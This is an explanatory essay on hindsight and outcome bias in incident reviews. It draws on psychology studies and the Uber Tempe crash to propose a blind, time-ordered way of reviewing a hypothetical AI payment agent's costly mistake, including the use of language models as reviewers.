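The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the founding experiments on hindsight bias in the 1970s. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), he describes giving students a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and asking how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read only the account. Four other groups read it with a final sentence that stated one of the outcomes as fact, a different one for each group, so three of the four endings were false.

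In all 24 comparisons, students who read that an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability than students who read no ending, by 10.8 percentage points on average. For example, students gave a British victory a 34% chance without an ending and 57% after reading that the British had won. Overall, reading the ending roughly doubled the odds students gave. By that measure, a reviewer who would otherwise give a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that the supplier's email was fake would give 33% in hindsight.

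Fischhoff then asked new students to answer as they would have done without knowing the outcome. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high, which was not a significant improvement. Other students had much the same task as an incident reviewer. They had to guess how students who did not know the outcome had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high.

The endings also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers became cautious only after some sharp defeats. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students given no ending rated this fact 4.28, those who believed the British had won rated it 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. Someone who picks out the important lines of an agent's log makes the same kind of judgement.

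Later research points to a moderate effect, with exceptions. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 61% of the time. In an earlier meta-analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (1991), Christensen-Szalanski and Willham called the overall effect small.

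FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's study, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated events as less foreseeable afterwards, the reverse of the usual bias, although their memories of their own predictions shifted towards what had happened. A company therefore can't correct a reviewer's judgement for hindsight bias by subtracting a fixed number of points.

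### Good decisions that end badly

A reviewer who knows the exact odds can still rate a decision lower because it turned out badly. This is called outcome bias. To isolate it, Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told 20 students the odds and asked them to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Across all the matched pairs, a good outcome added 0.70 points.

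Each student rated both versions of a case, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably hid part of the effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, showed each of 692 people only one version and found that ratings of the two versions differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. Even among people who said that outcomes should not count, the difference was 0.64 standard deviations.

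Hindsight bias also affects professional reviewers. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases where a patient was injured. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points. The opposite change raised it by 28 points.

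In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors scored identical diagnostic decisions. They gave an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. A score of 5 or less means insufficient.

The outcome can also influence what reviewers recommend. In *Investigators are human too* (2025), Lea, Budworth and colleagues showed 212 people the findings of hospital investigations and varied only what happened to the patient. Among members of the public, 25% chose a punitive recommendation after little or no harm and 34% after a death. Of the 41 experts in patient safety, six did so after little or no harm and ten after a death. Lea and colleagues think this bias may help explain why investigations so often blame individuals and leave the system alone. The equivalent after the €48,000 loss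 would be to tell the agent to be more careful instead of having the payment software compare account numbers.

Outcomes can still be legitimate evidence of how good a decision was. Baron and Hershey note that if the decision-maker had information the reviewer lacks, a bad result is some evidence of a poor decision. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, makes a similar case and finds that courts handle such evidence inconsistently. So the missing money was a good reason to open an investigation. But once the investigator has the complete 14:32 context, they can learn very little more about the decision's quality from the loss.

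### A judge's warning that made no difference

Courts face this problem whenever they decide whether someone should have taken a precaution. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, played 76 students a recorded hearing about a drawbridge in Duluth. An operator to watch the bridge in winter would cost the city $100,000 a year, and a flood would cost $1 million. Under Learned Hand's formula, the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

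| What students heard | Said the city should hire, or should have hired, the operator |
|---|---|
| A planning hearing before any flood | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| A trial after a flood | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| The same trial, with a warning from the judge about hindsight | 14 of 25 (56%) |

The judge had also asked students to think of ways events could have turned out differently. The students decided alone, so the experiment does not show whether jury discussion would help.

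Other remedies have a poor record. According to Kamin and Rachlinski, urging people to try harder, rewarding them for unbiased answers and explaining the bias to them had all failed in earlier research. Some studies reduced the bias by having people write down reasons why another outcome could have occurred, whereas the Duluth students only had to imagine another outcome. Roese and Vohs also recommend considering other explanations, but Guilbault and colleagues found that, on average, the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it.

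The most dependable remedy is to keep the outcome from the reviewer. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, recommends this for reviews of diagnostic errors, along with an independent panel and a structured assessment of the process. This is hard in court, because a jury will realise there has been an accident. A company reviewing its own agent can do it more easily, by choosing reviewers who haven't heard about the payment.

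### What was available and what stood out

Accident investigators have long warned against judging people by what became clear only later. A commentary printed with Fischhoff's paper quotes the safety researcher David Woods and colleagues, who wrote that knowing the outcome "makes the correct choice seem crystal clear" and hides the uncertainties and trade-offs people faced at the time.

Sidney Dekker's *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* (2002) distinguishes data that were available from data that people could have noticed, given their workload, their goals and how the data reached them. Dekker advises investigators to rebuild the situation as it unfolded and to ask why each action made sense at the time. For the accounts agent, this means asking whether a warning was in the context, and also where it appeared, what surrounded it and what the instructions told the agent to look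 for.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. In its 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's stored data to establish what its software had registered at each moment.

| Seconds before impact | What the software registered or did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classed her as a vehicle |
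| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, detected her, and the software classed her as "other" |
| 4.2 | Classed her as a vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classed her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Registered an unidentified object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Registered a bicycle fully in its path, then held back any emergency action for one second |
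| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow down |

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but the software never classed her as a pedestrian, and each time it changed her class it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. A reader given the 5.6-second figure without the rest of the table might think the software had recognised a pedestrian and driven on.

The reconstruction also showed that Uber's software was not designed to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms, and nobody can judge that choice without knowing how often false alarms occurred. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the backup driver's failure to watch the road, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

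### Finding the fatal line with a search box

Searching an agent's log makes it easy to repeat the mistake that Woods and Dekker describe. Suppose the accounts agent's log for 3 March has 9,000 lines. A reviewer searches for "fake supplier", a phrase chosen because of what happened at 14:32, and the 09:10 warning appears at the top of the screen, highlighted and on its own. The agent had read that warning among dozens of messages about tax codes, missing purchase orders and late deliveries, several of them also marked urgent.

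An introduction in *Hindsight bias* traces Fischhoff's interest in hindsight to Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on a similar case, Pearl Harbor. The book showed how people blamed the American commanders for missing signals that had been hard to distinguish from noise.

A fuller record might even make the bias worse. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*, a study of emergency medicine, suggests that reviewers with more information may search it for signs that confirm a bad outcome, such as unusual heart readings that meant little at the time. The researchers did not test this, but offered it as a reason their short cases might have understated the bias. If they are right, the complete logs an investigator needs to recover the context also give a biased reviewer more details that seem to confirm a bad outcome.

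Anyone who quotes a line from a log should also say how many similar lines the log contains and how many of them turned out to matter.

### Language models as reviewers

Companies increasingly use one language model to check another's work, as *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes. Some evidence suggests that outcomes bias these reviewers too. Jhang's *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites a study by Matsuura and colleagues (2026) in which models compared clinical timelines. The models' judgements shifted with the outcome in a way consistent with hindsight bias.

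Jhang's own experiment, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, offers a good way to test a model before using it as a reviewer. The model reads a short description of a situation and estimates the chance of a particular outcome under four conditions:

- before it learns what happened
- after it learns what happened, with an instruction to set this aside and predict from the situation alone
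- after it learns what happened, with the same request for a prediction but no instruction to set the outcome aside
- after it learns what happened, with the original question repeated

If a model estimates the chance of fraud at 15% before learning the outcome and at 35% after learning it and being told to ignore it, its hindsight shift is 20 points. If it also estimates 35% when it knows the outcome but isn't told to ignore it, the instruction had no effect.

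A model reviewer may also give a lucky agent too much credit. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" as a bias in which a judge looks only at whether the final result is correct and ignores errors in the reasoning. Such a judge could give full marks to an agent that paid a genuine supplier without checking anything.

Models have a large advantage over people here because they retain nothing between calls, so a company can create a blind reviewer just by leaving out the outcome. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) found that blinding helps with other biases, including models' tendency to flatter the user.

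Blinding fails if the reviewing model learned the outcome in training. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B whether Amazon's capital spending rose or fell in the third quarter of 2020. With no other information, it gave a probability of about 97% to a rise, which was correct. It showed practically no recall of this kind for periods after its training data ended. A current model could hardly review the Tempe crash blind, but it would not know from training how a private company's payment turned out.

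### A blind review in time order

The company can combine these remedies in one procedure.

1. Someone who will not judge the decision copies the record as it stood at 14:32. This person removes everything later, including the policy page of 4 March and any file name that mentions fraud.
2. The same person prepares nine other payments in the same way. Each followed an emailed change of bank details, involved a similar amount and reached the right supplier. Without them, reviewers would guess that the payment had gone wrong, because companies seldom review payments that went well.
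3. Reviewers receive each record in the order in which the agent received it. At each step they write down how likely they think fraud is and what they would do, and they can't change these answers later.
4. Before giving a verdict, they write down the best reason to think that the email is genuine and the best reason to think that it is fake.
5. A second group reviews the same payment knowing that the money went to a fraudster.
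6. The company reveals the outcome to everyone and publishes both groups' judgements in its report.

The third step is complicated in this case because a reviewer who has read the 09:10 warning will still remember it when judging the 14:32 decision, whereas the 13:00 summary had probably removed it from the agent's context. The company therefore needs some reviewers to judge the agent's decision from the 14:32 context alone. Others can go through the whole day and judge the system, including the software that wrote the summary.

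Suppose that each group has 12 people, with these invented results.

| Reviewers | Would have stopped the €48,000 payment | Would have stopped a matched payment, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Blind, with the 14:32 context only | 5 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Knew the outcome, with the same context | 10 of 12 | Not asked |

The rise from five to ten suggests half of the informed group's criticism came from knowing the outcome, although groups of 12 are too small for an exact figure. The small gap between five and three suggests little in the context set this payment apart from the ones that went well. If 11 blind reviewers had stopped it and only one had stopped a typical matched payment, the company could fairly say the signs of fraud were plain at the time. Rerunning the agent is a separate check, because it shows how often the same context leads the agent to pay.

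The wording of the final report also needs checking for hindsight bias. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark for finding sources of bias in news articles, lists signs such as the phrase "anyone could have seen this coming" and citing early warnings while ignoring the uncertainty around them.

### Six genuine warnings in four hundred

Reviewers also need to know how often warnings like the one at 09:10 turn out to be genuine. Suppose the company received 400 similar notices in the year before the payment, and six were genuine, meaning that a fraudulent email did arrive. A reviewer who knows the outcome reads the 09:10 warning as one of the six, but on the morning of 3 March, based on that record, it had a 1.5% chance of being genuine.

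The email with the new account number should have raised that estimate. Suppose such an email followed all six genuine notices and 20 of the 394 false alarms. The chance of fraud after a notice and a change of account was then

6 / (6 + 20) ≈ 23%

This is about 15 times the original figure, but an honest change of bank would still have been the more likely explanation. The sender's odd address would have further raised the chance of fraud for anyone who noticed it.

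The agent may still have been wrong to pay. At 23%, the expected loss is about €11,000, which makes the case for a €15 phone call far stronger than the earlier estimate of €240 did. Calling after all 400 notices would cost €6,000 a year, an eighth of the money lost in this one payment. A report could therefore fairly say that the company should have required a call, but not that the agent ignored an obvious fraud.

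An undetected fraud would appear in the count as a false alarm, making the notices look less reliable than they were. The company should also exclude cases it discovered after 3 March, so that the count is one it could have made that day.

### Whether an agent deserves the same allowance

Some people will object that this procedure is too lenient toward a machine. Investigators make allowances for human operators because people get tired, are interrupted and can attend to only a few things at once. A model receives its entire context again with every call, and it does not tire between 09:10 and 14:32. If the warning had remained in the summary, the company could fairly be held to every word of the warning. A company that uses an agent because it reads faster than a clerk would also have a weak case for arguing that there was too much to read.

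The objection is right about fatigue, but models do not use everything in a long context equally well. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo questions, each with 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. The model answered correctly about 76% of the time when that document came first, 63% when it came last and 54% when it was in the middle. With no documents, it answered correctly 56% of the time.

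Newer models do much better on simple searches of this kind. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) set a harder test, in which the question and the relevant sentence had hardly any words in common, so the model had to infer the connection. GPT-4o's score fell from 99% on short texts to 70% at 32,000 tokens. The accounts agent would have faced a similar difficulty if the warning had mentioned "messages impersonating vendors" and the email had mentioned only "our updated remittance details". Even when a model finds the relevant text, a long input can reduce its performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* reported drops of between 14% and 85%.

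These percentages can't be applied to a model from late 2026 without testing it. They do show that Dekker's distinction between available and noticeable information makes sense for software. A clerk may miss a line because it is late in the day, whereas a model may miss it because of its position, its wording or the amount of text around it.

The company can also measure a model's weakness in advance, which it can't do with a clerk's occasional lapse. Before letting the agent pay anyone, it could have placed a one-line warning at various points in contexts of 41,000 tokens and counted how often the agent acted on it. If the agent did so only 60% of the time, a reviewer should not assume that the warning was obvious to it on 3 March, and should ask why the company relied on the agent to notice.
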